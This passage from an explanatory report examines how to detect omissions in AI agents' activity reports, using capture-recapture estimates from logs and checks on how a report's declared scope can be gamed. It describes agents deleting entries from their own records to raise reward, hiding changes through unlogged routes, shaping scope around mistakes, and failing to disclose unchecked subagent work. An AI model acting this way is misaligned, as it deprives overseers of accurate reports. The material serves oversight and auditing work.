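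The report would be usable, though imprecise, if the agent left actions out at random, but selective omissions could push the estimate in either direction, depending on which actions the agent chose to mention. Suppose most of the 20 actions in the report had bypassed the gateway, and only eight appeared in the gateway's log. The estimate would be 20 × 150 / 8, or 375. The manager should therefore leave the report out of the calculation and use it only as the document she is checking.

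Some actions can't appear in either log. If a script on the agent's machine copies 20 files and neither log records file operations, the true total is 220, but the counts in the table and the estimate of 200 don't change. Takamatsu and colleagues explain that an item no list can record contributes nothing to the overlap, so no calculation based on the overlap will count it. The manager can claim only that about five more actions of the kinds these logs can record are missing from both. To find out what other kinds there are, she has to check the agent's tools and permissions.

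## How well the overlap estimate works on agent logs

Theodoro tested capture-recapture on agent logs in five studies, published in November 2026, and knew of no earlier attempt. Theodoro preregistered all five, fixing the estimator and the pass mark in a dated commit before making the runs they applied to. A separate program recorded every action in a ledger that the estimator never read, and this ledger gave the true total for each run.

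To pass, the method needed its 95% intervals to contain the true total at least 90% of the time. The studies counted only actions that change something or send data out. They didn't count file reads, so even a perfect estimate wouldn't help the accounts manager find out whether the agent had opened the payroll folder.

### A test with real log failures

In the fifth study, the logs lost entries because the logging software failed. Two programs replayed recorded sessions in which DeepSeek and GLM models had worked through queues of tickets. One program sent its calls through an open-source gateway, the other sent them straight to the server, and the two shared no numbering. Each run replayed 24 sessions, with start times spread across 100 seconds and a total of 316 to 353 actions.

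Each action could leave a trace in three records: the calling programs' telemetry, the receiving side's access logs, and the end state, including any outgoing messages. Separate relays carried the telemetry and the access logs to storage. In the main condition, Theodoro killed both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

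The estimator pairs the end state with the two logs merged into one list. If *T* actions are only in the merged logs, *E* only in the end state and *B* in both, the estimated number missing from all three records is

*T* × *E* / *B*

Suppose a run has 330 actions and the two logs together hold 275 of them. If the end state shows 60% of all actions, whether or not the logs recorded them, it holds 165 of the 275 and 33 of the other 55. That leaves 110 actions only in the logs, and the estimate is

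110 × 33 / 165 = 22

The 308 actions seen in at least one record plus the estimated 22 seen in none give 330, the correct total. These proportions are close to the averages in the study.

The interval needs more care, because an outage removes a run of consecutive entries and not a scattering of single ones. The estimator therefore measures how much the pattern of recording varies between sessions and expresses it as a dispersion factor φ, which is never below 1. With ℓ(*N*) as the log-likelihood of a total *N*, the interval contains every whole number for which

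ℓ(*N*) ≥ ℓ_max − 1.92φ

With φ = 1 this is the ordinary 95% profile-likelihood interval. A larger φ makes it wider.

### 269 of 277, or 269 of 300

Theodoro planned 300 runs in the main condition and excluded 23 for breaking the study's integrity rules, mostly because the replay made a call more than a quarter of a second late. The interval contained the true total in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, or 97%. Allowing for chance, the interval coverage is between 94.4% and 98.5%, so the method passed, although Theodoro had predicted it would fail.

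If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%. The range is then 85.7% to 92.6%, which includes the pass mark, so the method neither passes nor clearly fails.

The fairer figure seems to be 269 out of 277. The runs took place on a laptop, and its power log shows that most of the 23 excluded runs happened close to a period of sleep or during a stretch on low battery. Runs with no outage had the same trouble during that stretch, so the lost log entries probably didn't cause it. Twenty of the excluded runs still left a full record, and the interval contained the true total in 19 of them. Adding those 19 would give 288 of 300. Theodoro worked this out after seeing the results, so it describes these runs and is not a second test.

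A more serious weakness is that the runs share sessions. Each run drew its 24 sessions from a pool of 72, and up to 100 runs used the same pool, so the 277 runs provide less information than 277 independent runs would. The method would still pass if they were equivalent to only about 68 independent runs. Theodoro's best estimate of the effect of this sharing puts the equivalent at about 95, but the real number could be below 40. Settling this would require new sessions, with none used in more than one run.

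The estimates were accurate, with a median error of 3.9 actions and a median interval width of 32. Seven of the eight intervals that missed the true count ended one to five actions below it, and the other started nine above it. From an estimate of 330 give or take 16, a manager could tell that her logging software is losing a fifth of its entries, but not whether two changes to bank details had gone unrecorded.

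### Simpler counts on the same runs

| Method | Runs in which the interval contained the true total | Median error (actions) | Median interval width (actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged logs paired with the end state | 269 of 277 | 3.9 | 32.0 |
| The same two lists with Chapman's ordinary interval | 250 of 277 | 4.0 | 23.9 |
| Gaps in the sequence numbers | 34 of 277 | 14.3 | 5.5 |
| The two logs without the end state | 10 of 277 | 50.7 | 3.6 |
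| Distinct actions in any record (the union) | 2 of 277 | 22.0 | None |
| The agent's own log, taken as complete | 0 of 277 | 62.0 | None |

Without the end state, the estimate recovered almost none of the missing actions. An average of 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate based on the logs alone fell short by 54. Both logs had gone down in the same outage, as in the invented example of 200 actions.

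Theodoro points out that this condition can't show how well two logs would do if their relays failed independently. A harsher condition, in which each relay had its own outage and one of the calling programs stopped permanently, gives a hint. Estimates from the two logs alone succeeded in 9 of 51 usable runs, compared with 49 for the estimator that used the end state.

The estimate was closer to the truth than the sequence-gap count in 223 of the 277 runs, although the gap count was computed without access to the end state. It was closer than the union in 261 runs, but that is a weak test because the estimate is the union plus a number that can't be negative. It was closer than the larger of the gap count and the union in 219 runs, which is still a convincing margin.

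With no outage, the estimate equalled the true total in every usable run except one, where the software failed to return a number. All the logs were complete in that run, so the failure was a bug, which Theodoro has since fixed.

### Why the end state helped

The estimate is right only if actions missing from both logs are visible in the end state as often as all other actions. Across the 277 runs, 59.6% of the actions missing from both logs were visible there, close to the 60.4% for the rest.

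The estimate was accurate partly because the sessions started at staggered times. The end state showed only 44% of the actions in the first fifth of a session but 81% of those in the last fifth, as expected when later tickets undo earlier work. An outage hit some sessions near the beginning and others near the end, so the difference mostly averaged out. Theodoro calculates that the estimate would be too low by about 0.32 for each lost action if an outage were confined to the first fifth of every session, and too high by 0.44 if it were confined to the last fifth.

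The accounts agent has one session a day, so errors in the estimate would not average out. If its logs went down early in the shift and lost 40 actions, the estimated total could be about 13 too low. A similar outage just before closing time could make it 18 too high.

A wider interval gives some protection. Theodoro also calculated an interval that let the odds ratio between the two lists range from 1 to 1.5, rather than assuming that the lists are independent. Sun and colleagues use a similar assumption. This interval contained the true total in 271 runs, and the average width rose from 33 to 40 actions. However, Theodoro chose the limits after seeing the results. An odds ratio of 1 or more also allows only for estimates that are too low, so it wouldn't help with the outage at closing time.

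### Failures with no warning

In the other four studies, an agent worked through tickets about customer orders or computer infrastructure. The harness's log, the gateway's log and the end state recorded its actions. Theodoro then simulated deleting entries thousands of times and applied a log-linear model, using a program to choose the model's pairwise interactions by statistical fit. The simulations show how each kind of loss affects the estimate, but not how common each kind is in practice.

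| What went wrong | Interval coverage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by content, customer orders | 89.3% | 94.8% with exact IDs |
| Matching by content, infrastructure | 40.1% | 94.6% with exact IDs |
| A batch tool that no log itemises | 75.9% | 94.9% with one entry per operation |
| All of a script's entries lost together | 46.9% | 95.2% if lost one at a time |
| Loss 20% higher for actions the end state can't show | 18.7% | No repair |
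| Twelve consecutive actions lost together | 55.9% | 95.2% with a wider interval |

Matching by content fails when an agent does the same thing twice. Suppose it adds the same note to an order at 10:00 and again at 10:05. If the harness's log loses the 10:00 entry and the gateway's log loses the 10:05 entry, the two remaining entries look like a match. A reviewer would count one action recorded in both logs, when there were two actions, each missing from one log. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu, 2024) describes the same source of bias in official statistics, where records often lack a shared ID.

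The customer-order test initially passed with 94.0%, but failed when Theodoro repeated it with 30 new sets of random deletions. Using IDs from the harness fixed this failure, but raised the infrastructure result only to 85.9%, because rows in the end state have no ID. The 94.6% in the table depended on IDs from the ledger, which no auditor would have.

IDs don't help if the entries are wrong. When 5% of the entries in all three records were duplicates, interval coverage fell to 9.4%. When 5% were forged, coverage was zero. In Takamatsu and colleagues' trial, a more careful search program lowered the share of false hits from 18% to 13%, and the estimate fell from 1.22 to 1.14 times the true value. The program also found nearly three times as large a share of the real uses, but this didn't affect the ratio of the estimate to the true value. The researchers recommend checking a random sample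 of matches and reporting, alongside the estimate, how many are right. A manager could do this in an hour and would learn more from it than from the width of the interval.

The harness and the gateway logged each of the batch tool's scripts as one call, so an operation inside a script could appear only in the end state. If a later ticket undid the operation, it didn't appear anywhere. The overlap between the logs on other actions did not indicate how many such operations there were. Also, 86% of actions went through the tool, while Theodoro had expected at most 30%.

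The software reported missing actions in 99.5% of these trials, but it also did so in every trial without a batch tool, so that report isn't a useful warning. The intervals averaged 334 actions wide instead of 39, which could warn only someone who knows what width to expect. A second model ran 97% of its actions through scripts. Its intervals averaged 4,781 actions wide but contained the true total only 20% of the time.

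Reading the operations out of each script's text solves this problem but leaves another. If a log then loses all of a script's entries at once, the model treats that one event as dozens of independent losses. Losing twelve consecutive actions in an outage has the same effect. The dispersion factor from the live test corrects for outages by making the interval 2.5 to 3 times as wide, though interval coverage on a set of longer sessions was still 89.4%, just below the pass mark. The wider interval helped little when all three records shared a loss rate that changed from session to session, raising coverage from 43% to 50% for customer orders and from 12% to 17% for infrastructure.

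Loss that depends on the action is worse, because it makes the estimate fall when it should rise. In the run of 330 actions, the end state can't show 132 of them, and the logs lost 22 of those. Suppose the logs had instead lost 44. Only 88 actions would then be in the logs alone, and the estimate would be

88 × 33 / 165 = 17.6

although 44 actions are now missing from every record. The number missing has doubled and the estimate has gone down.

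In Theodoro's simulations, interval coverage fell to 64.7% when the loss rate for such actions was a tenth higher and to 18.7% when it was a fifth higher, while the intervals barely widened. Coverage recovered to 90.7% when the loss rate was four fifths higher, but the average interval was then 1,903 actions wide, too wide to be of practical use.

### When a sequence counter is better

When a counter's last number isn't available, the manager has to count the gaps between surviving entries and estimate how many entries are missing from the end. Theodoro compared that method with the three-record estimate on the same simulated losses.

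| How entries went missing | Three-record estimate | Sequence counter |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, at random | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| 20% more often for actions the end state can't show | 25.4% | 95.2% |
| In blocks of twelve | 57.4% | 0.0% |
| At a rate that all three records shared and that varied by session | 19.4% | 48.0% |
| One at a time, with 5% of actions bypassing the gateway | 92.6% | 0.2% |

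The percentages are the coverage of intervals computed without the dispersion factor. The 25.4% and 57.4% figures come from rerunning two of the earlier simulations with different random draws.

The counter works well even when some kinds of action are more likely to be lost than others, because a missing number leaves the same gap whether it belonged to a search or a deletion. When losses are scattered at random, its intervals are also about a third narrower than the overlap estimate's. It fails when actions bypass it. It also works poorly when entries are lost in blocks, probably because some blocks are lost from the end of a session, where no later number reveals the gap.

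The counter is therefore the better choice when every action has to pass through it and entries go missing independently. The accounts firm's gateway doesn't meet the first condition, because 40 of the 200 actions never reached it.

### Six conditions to check in advance

Because the output contains no reliable warning, Theodoro concludes that a reviewer has to judge the estimate by the design of the system. The six conditions below come with practical checks that the accounts manager could carry out with her vendor's help.

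1. No trusted counter already numbers every action. This is a reason to use the estimate at all, and the estimate can still be accurate without it. The manager should ask which components number their requests and whether any route avoids them.
2. The records can be matched exactly, preferably by an ID that the harness adds and the model can't change. She can have the agent make the same change twice and see whether each record distinguishes the two. In the live test, matching without trusted IDs worked just as well, because few actions were alike.
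3. At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and neither loses a batch as a unit. She can list the agent's tools and permissions, run a script with ten known operations, and look for ten entries in each log.
4. At least one record is of a different kind, so that it misses actions for different reasons. She should trace how each record travels to storage.
5. The actions that the logs lose together are as visible in the different record as all the others. She can stop the log relays during a test shift of known actions, then compare the share of lost and surviving actions that the end state shows. She should repeat this at different times of day.
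6. The interval allows for losses in blocks. She can delete a block of entries from a complete test log and see whether the interval still contains the known total.

The fifth condition is the hardest to establish and the most likely to change unnoticed. If the accounts agent starts correcting its own invoices more often, the end state will show fewer of its actions, perhaps mainly those from the busy hours when the relays fail.

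Theodoro has published a program that reads a map of a firm's logs and checks some of this, such as whether all the records arrive by the same route. It can't check whether the map is accurate. The live test also never varied the conditions one at a time, and it had no batch tool, so the third condition was assumed rather than tested.

### Security flaws and wrong labels

Other projects have used capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology, to count things that language models overlook. The method appeared in computer security as early as April 2015, when USENIX, an association for computing researchers and engineers, published a column that applied it to the question of whether patching software matters.

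Theodoro describes two trials from 2026. In VSAT, Daishiro Hirashima estimates how complete a language model's security audit of a web application is. The model audits the application through several "lenses", each producing a list of flaws, and Hirashima uses the overlap between the lists to estimate how many flaws are missing from all of them. In the other trial, Parit Kansal used language models as judges to count wrong labels in data. The intervals were valid but too wide to be better than counting the errors the judges had found.

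Security audits are a difficult case for the method because models find some kinds of flaw reliably and others never. Snyk, a security company, had models review ten small JavaScript projects five times each and compared the results with 44 findings from its own scanner. According to *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found every SQL injection flaw in that set but none of the insecure connections or missing protections against forged requests. If every lens used that model, the lists would probably agree well on the injection flaws and omit the others, so the audit would look nearly complete. Models also sometimes report safe code that looks vulnerable, which raises the estimate. The two errors could cancel out, but this isn't guaranteed.

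Judges that share errors cause a similar problem when the task is to find wrong labels. Kohli found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine judges were worth only about two independent votes, so three of them may well agree because they overlook the same errors.

Matching entries in agent logs is easier than deciding whether two reviewers have described the same flaw, because a log entry normally refers to one definite action.

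### Omissions that someone intends

Nothing in the live test removed or altered an entry on purpose. An outage drops whatever is passing through the relay, while an agent can choose which action to hide and how. Theodoro cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own records when asked to, and sometimes unasked when doing so raised their reward, so deliberate concealment needs to be taken seriously.

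If an agent deleted an entry from the harness's log alone, the access log would still show the action. The estimator would still account for it, and a simple comparison of the two logs would identify it. The estimate is needed only for actions missing from every record. An agent trying to conceal something would naturally choose actions that leave no trace in the end state, such as changing a supplier's bank details through an unlogged route and changing them back a day later.

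That is an extreme form of the most damaging case in the simulations. In the run of 330 actions, each additional action hidden from both logs and the end state lowers the estimated total by 1.2. Of that, 1 is the unseen action itself and 0.2 is the resulting drop in the estimate of missing actions. If the agent can also write false entries with convincing IDs, it can raise or lower the estimate as it chooses.

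Theodoro ran one test with an uncooperative agent, using simulated losses. The prompt explained how the count worked and asked the agent to make it come out too low. When entries went missing one at a time, interval coverage was still 94.0%. The agent mainly responded by changing how it used scripts. Eleven of 23 sessions contained none, compared with one under the normal prompt. No agent found a route outside the logged channels. These results are only mildly reassuring, because each agent had a single session, no feedback and no hint that the batch tool was the weak point. A model that had practised against the estimator during training could be much better at lowering the count.

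A random sample would be harder to evade. In *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a fairly small random sample as one of the lists to count recurrent cancers in Georgia's cancer registry. They argue that this is easier to defend than ordinary capture-recapture. Random selection makes that list independent of the other by design, whatever the other list tends to miss.

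A firm could do something similar by having a component outside the agent's control keep a full record of one call in ten, chosen at random regardless of content. Suppose this sample holds 20 of the accounts agent's 200 actions, and 18 of those 20 are also among the 180 actions in the agent's log. The estimated total is 180 × 20 / 18, or 200. The standard error is about 13 actions, so the manager can learn little from one shift, but a month of shifts would give a useful estimate of how much the log leaves out. The agent can't know which calls the component will keep, so it gains nothing by choosing carefully what to leave out of its own log.

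However, the component has to be somewhere that every action passes through. If the firm has such a place and can afford the storage, it should record every call there and compare the lists directly. For the accounts agent, the accounting system's own log would show the change of bank details and its reversal, even though the final row looks untouched. Collecting that log protects against concealment better than any estimate from the logs the firm already has.

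## How the declared scope of a report can be gamed

Every check so far depends on knowing what the report was supposed to cover. The accounts agent's report mentions 20 of the 195 recorded actions, and the manager counts the other 175 as unreported because she expected an account of the whole shift. If the report had been headed "Invoices entered and queries about missing purchase orders", it would have been complete. The two changes of bank details and the deleted invoice would not have counted as omissions, but the manager would still have had no reason to ring the suppliers.

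*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "complete within scope" to mean that the reader has an acceptable record for everything the declared rules required by a stated cutoff. Records can meet this standard even if the rules required the wrong things.

A scope can also be wrong by accident. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification tools that fingerprinted the content at 3,413 public addresses. It excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of those, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most that the tool would read. The fingerprint of such a response is correct and anyone can sign it, but it doesn't cover any content past that limit.

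### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues call a claim about an agent auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. They adapted this from an international assurance standard, under which a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available before accepting a job. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of the four things.

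Their claim about policy P-7 began as a broader statement by the firm, "a person approves every external email".

| Element | Original statement | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint |
| Actions and period | "Every external email", with no dates | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to outside addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
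| Records and writers | None | The agent's log; the authorization server's log of grants; the mail gateway's log of deliveries |
| Decision rule | None | One proven violation contradicts the claim; support needs a complete gateway log and a valid grant for every email; anything else is undecidable |

Zhao and colleagues point out that the rewritten claim is narrower. It excludes emails without attachments, covers only one version of the policy, and lets a person approve several documents for the same recipient at once. Excluding emails without attachments matters most, because the claim would not cover an agent that pasted a confidential summary into the body of an email. If the agent sent 300 external emails in March and 60 had attachments, the claim would cover a fifth of them.

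In another respect the new version is stricter. The firm could have argued that the chat-window confirmation for email tx-23 met the original wording, but the confirmation isn't an approval under P-7.

A claim often has to be narrowed before anyone can check it. A firm abuses this when it verifies the narrow claim but keeps advertising the broad one. Zhao and colleagues advise firms to write each public claim in the four-part form before publishing it and to keep the completed worksheet with it, so that a buyer can see both versions. The worksheet also has a row for what can't be established from records, such as what the approver understood.

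### Drawing the scope around an omission

An agent, or the people who configure it, can choose a report's scope to leave out an awkward action. There are several ways to do this, and most also happen innocently.

| How the scope is drawn | What the accounts agent could leave out | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Time window: "work done from 9:00 to 17:00" | Reminders that its script emails at six the next morning | Start each period where the last one ended, and read the logs on both sides of the boundary |
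| Definition of an action: "records changed" | Opening the payroll folder | Apply the definition to the logs and count the entries it excludes, by type |
| Delegated work: "actions I took" | Anything that a subagent or batch script did | List every process the agent started and every account it used, then search the services' logs for them |
| Excluded systems: "activity in the accounting system" | Two messages to the wrong supplier | Compare the named systems with the agent's permissions and the hosts it contacted |
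| Scope written after the work | Whatever went wrong | Compare it with the original task, or with a copy that someone else has held since before the run |
| Vague phrase: "all relevant files" | Any file it didn't open | Ask for the list and the total, then compare them with the folder |

Time windows can be ambiguous because an action has several times associated with it. Wu and colleagues distinguish when an event happened, when a system created the record, when the reader first received it, and the cutoff for the assessment. Suppose the agent deletes an invoice at 16:58 and the log entry appears at 17:03. If today's report covers actions logged by 17:00 and tomorrow's covers actions taken after 17:00, the deletion is in neither. A scope declaration should use the same type of time and the same clock every day.

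In one of Wu and colleagues' invented cases, the reader receives the record of an action's final result after the deadline. Wu and colleagues then treat the account as complete but keep the missed deadline in the assessment. This is a sensible rule for agents too, since otherwise an agent could leave gaps in its report and fill them only when somebody asked.

An agent can leave nearly everything it did out of a report by choosing how to define an action or a change. In the data that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, the content behind 298 addresses changed between two visits, but in 294 cases its length stayed the same. A report that defined a change as a change in length would have listed only four of the 298. An agent that counts each batch call as one action can report "one update" when its script rewrote the details of 50 suppliers.

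An agent can easily leave out failed attempts by declaring a scope that excludes them. In Wu and colleagues' example, an agent disables a software account, and the records for one selected attempt are complete, but nobody knows whether there were others. Similarly, an accounting agent that sent a payment twice by mistake and then corrected it could declare only the correction and report that flawlessly. The declared scope should therefore cover every attempt, including those that failed.

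Choosing the scope after the work is the most general trick, since it can produce any of the others. Wu and colleagues rule out two versions of it that a reader might not notice. The first is inferring from a short trail that the system refused an action. A refused action has no later records, so its trail can be legitimately short, but lost records would look the same. The second is building the list of expected records from the ones that arrived, which would make every set of records count as complete.

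Vague phrases can mislead without being false. In Smyth and colleagues' security audit of 100 files, GPT-5.6-terra described a review "covering every registered HTTP route" (every web address the application answers) and listed topics such as authentication and exports. It had never opened 25 of the files, most of them in the layer of code behind those routes. A reader could easily assume that the listed topics covered the whole application. The agent read all four files with planted defects in full and still missed two defects, so the unopened files didn't cause those misses. The scope statement was still misleading, and adding "75 of 100 files opened" would have corrected it.

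### A benchmark for gaming repeated audits

Whoever writes a report can game the scope of a figure, as well as of a list, by choosing which cases to include. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this for regulated firms that repeatedly report a rate to an auditor, with the EU's rules for large online platforms in mind. They don't simulate agents or lists of actions. For the accounts agent, the nearest equivalent would be a weekly figure for the share of invoices it matched correctly, calculated from invoices it selected.

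Each simulation has 12 reports, which stand for six years of half-yearly reporting. The true rate moves a little at random between reports. Each time, the firm reports a rate and the number of cases behind it, normally 1,000. The auditor commits to a policy first, and the firm then commits to one of five reporting strategies:

- Delay: the firm reports the true rate from two reports earlier.
- Drift: it adds five percentage points every time.
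- Cherry-pick: it makes five estimates of the rate, as if by five defensible definitions, and reports the highest.
- Attrition: whenever the true rate is below 40%, it reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds five points.
- Off-audit drift: it reports honestly when it expects an audit and adds five points otherwise.

The auditor has five policies. The first is a single audit of the sixth report, and the second is an audit of every third report. Under the third, the auditor checks four randomly chosen reports, and the dates are announced. The fourth is the same as the second, but with an automatic flag if a report is based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, called escalation, the auditor plans to check the fifth and ninth reports, but checks every later report once a gap exceeds four points.

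The table gives the average number of reports the firm filed before the first one the auditor flagged. A value of 12 means the auditor never flagged any.

| Strategy | Single audit | Every third | Four random, announced | Every third, with minimum of 500 cases | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
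| Attrition | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Off-audit drift | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The attrition runs start from a true rate of 30%, so that the strategy is active, and the others from 50%.

Burnat and Davidson also calculate two totals for the misstatement that gets through. For the cases included in the report, they multiply each misstatement by the number of included cases and add up the results for the unaudited reports. They do the same for the cases the firm left out, but add up the results for all 12 reports.

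If the auditor checks every third report, eight of the twelve go unaudited. Drift would put 8 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 400 in the first account and nothing in the second. Attrition active throughout would put 8 × 100 × 0.05 = 40 in the first and 12 × 900 × 0.05 = 540 in the second. The simulated averages for attrition were 39 and 534. An auditor who looked only at the included cases would think attrition was a tenth as bad as drift, when the firm had moved the misstatement to people the report no longer described. Burnat and Davidson warn against adding the two accounts together, and neither account measures harm.

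### The same misstatement with fewer cases

Attrition works because of how the auditor allows for chance. In the simulation, she flags a report only if

|reported rate − true rate| > 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

where *p* is the reported rate and *n* the number of cases. At a reported rate of 50%, the threshold with 1,000 cases is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031

and with 100 cases it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 100) = 0.098

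The threshold is 3.1 points for a report on 1,000 cases and 9.8 points for a report on 100, so the auditor flags a five-point misstatement in the larger report and passes it in the smaller one.

Burnat and Davidson state this as a short lemma about auditors who fix their audit dates in advance and rely on this rule alone. The lemma covers any misstatement that lies between the two thresholds in every report. If some reports go unaudited, the firm can put the misstatement in those. If the auditor checks every report, the firm can still pass every audit by reducing the number of cases in each report, so auditing more often prevents only the first method.

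The rule is more lenient than it needs to be. The simulated auditor knows the true rate for the whole population, so she can see the five-point gap and accepts it only because a sample of 100 could differ that much by chance. But chance wouldn't raise the rate by five points in every report. If she pooled the four audited reports, she would have 400 cases and a threshold of 4.9 points at a reported rate of 50%, just low enough to flag the firm. Burnat and Davidson didn't test pooling, and they call their rule deliberately simplified.

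The simulations can't show how often real firms use these strategies, because they assign the strategies no costs or rewards and use numbers chosen to produce the effects. They are more useful for showing which defence can stop which strategy.

### How well the defences work

One of the easiest defences, though not part of the benchmark, is to fix the scope before the work starts and give a copy to someone other than the agent. This stops the agent from shaping the scope around its mistakes, but a fixed scope can be too rigid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends registering evaluation plans in advance but letting auditors adjust the scope as they go, because important problems may only appear during the work. It also warns that a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in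 substance.

Both recommendations can be followed if additions and removals are treated differently. The accounts agent should be free to add items outside the declared scope to its report, such as an odd email about bank details, but not to leave out anything within that scope. If it couldn't reach the shared drive that day, the drive stays in scope and the report lists it as unchecked.

The second defence is a list of exclusions with the size of each. Ghanem and Al-Bander require every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what it excludes and why. If a record doesn't state its scope, an auditor may draw conclusions only about the part that was observed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) mentions a similar practice for changes to public registries, where each record lists the claims it doesn't support next to those it does.

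The number of actions a report excludes matters as much as the list of what it excludes. A manager learns very little from "Routine activity excluded", but she can see where to look if the report states "Excluded: 150 searches and look-ups, and 25 other changes, deletions and messages". A program can produce those counts from the logs without asking the agent. It should break them down by kind of action, because the two changes of bank details would look trivial as "2 of 175" in a single total.

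Requiring a minimum number of cases was the only policy in the benchmark that caught attrition, and it did so at the first audit. The minimum was 500, more than the 385 needed to expose a five-point misstatement at a reported rate of 50%. But this policy also flags an honest firm that has only 300 cases. For an agent, a minimum share of the available cases would work better than a fixed number. A report on 45 of the 50 invoices that arrived is fine, while one on 45 of 500 needs an explanation of how the agent chose them.

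Escalation limits the damage once the auditor has noticed something. Against drift, it halved the misstatement in the included cases, from 400 with audits of every third report to 200. Against attrition, the first gap of five points triggered extra audits, eight in all, but the auditor applied the same lenient threshold in each and passed the report. Against off-audit drift, she never saw a gap, so she never escalated. The misstatement reached 500, worse than with audits of every third report, because her basic schedule had only two audits. The accounts manager could escalate after any discrepancy, for example by reading every change and message for a month after finding one that the report had left out, but she still needs a first check that can find the omission.

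Keeping the audit dates secret defeats off-audit drift. Burnat and Davidson reran the four random audits without telling the firm the dates. A firm that added five points to every report was flagged in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 reports. A firm that guessed the four dates and reported honestly on those was also flagged in all 30, after an average of 2.1 reports. This is expected, since the firm escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. The firm knew the policy in both cases, so only the dates have to be secret.

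Keeping the audit schedule private also has limits. A firm that misstated one of its 12 reports would have a two-in-three chance of escaping four random audits. Attrition would still pass an audit on any date, because it exploits the auditor's rule rather than her timetable.

All of these defences have to allow for honest errors. When honest firms reported rates with ordinary sampling error, four audits flagged between 16.5% and 19.5% of them at least once. A stricter threshold, adjusted for the number of audits, cut this to 6.5% or less. But when every third report was audited, catching cherry-picking then took 4.2 reports instead of 2.7. A manager who escalates after any discrepancy should expect to escalate honest errors fairly often.

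### Carving out a subcontractor

Accountants have a formal way to leave part of the work out of an audit report. A company that runs other firms' payrolls may subcontract some of the work, and its clients' auditors want assurance about all of it. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), its edition of an international standard, allows two methods. Under the inclusive method, the report covers the subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the report describes what the subcontractor does, but the audit excludes the subcontractor's controls.

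The standard attaches conditions to a carve-out. The auditor's report must name the method, describe the subcontracted activities, and state that the audit didn't cover the subcontractor's controls. The payroll company's own monitoring of the subcontractor stays in scope. Before accepting the job, the auditor must determine that the scope isn't so limited that the report is unlikely to be useful to its readers. The auditor must also make sure that the criteria for judging the company's description of its system cover whether the description "omits or distorts information relevant to the scope", in the words of the Australian edition, AUASB's *ASAE 3402 Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organisation* (2017).

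If a company wants to change an audit's scope partway through, it needs a reasonable justification. Being unable to arrange access to a subcontractor can justify a change, but expecting the auditor to criticise part of the audit doesn't justify dropping that part. An agent needs a similar rule. If it couldn't open the shared drive, it should report that gap, but it shouldn't hide changes to bank details by claiming they weren't part of the main task.

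An agent's obvious subcontractor is a subagent. A main agent that writes "two subagents reviewed the contracts, and I haven't checked their work" has honestly carved that work out of its report's scope. In Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment, main agents almost never disclosed this kind of gap. But even an honest carve-out leaves the reader to find out what the subagents did. If each subagent also carves out the work of its own helpers, the reading of the contracts may not be covered by any report.

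Agents also have less reason to carve out work than payroll companies do. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, the inclusive method is generally feasible only if the two organisations are related or their contract provides for it. A subagent usually runs in the same harness as the main agent, and the harness can log both. The inclusive method should therefore be the default, and firms should carve out only outside services whose logs they can't get.

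### What a scope statement should contain

Two proposals for reporting on AI systems set out what a scope statement needs. Both are about evaluations of models and companies, but most of their requirements also suit an agent's report. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard template for describing the context of an evaluation. Its checklist covers the exact version of the system, the components included, the aspects explicitly excluded, any extra tools the system had, and the changes that would make the findings obsolete. They argue that without a stated scope, readers may assume an evaluation covered more than it did.

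Staufer and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 2 to score how thoroughly 20 published evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 described what was evaluated and what access and resources the evaluators had. The scores don't measure how good the evaluations were. Every report gave at least some account of what was evaluated, with five scoring 2 and 15 scoring 1. For access and resources, none scored 2 and 13 scored 0, so most reports gave readers no way to judge what the evaluators had been unable to see.

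Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to include a section on scope that lists the risks assessed, any exclusions, and the reason for each, such as limited resources, inapplicability or denial of access. A reader can ignore the exclusion of a risk that doesn't apply, but they say the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a company denied access without good reason. For the highest levels of assurance, they also want ways to detect withheld information, including random sampling of logs, so that nobody has to take the list of exclusions on trust.

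The manager could write a single declaration that combines these requirements with the four elements, and attach it to every report from the accounts agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Reporting policy, version 2; the declaration lapses if the model, tools or permissions change |
| Actions | Every read, change, deletion and message; each operation in a batch and each failed attempt counts |
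| Who acted | The agent, its subagents, and any script or scheduled job they created |
| Systems | Mail server, shared drive and accounting system |
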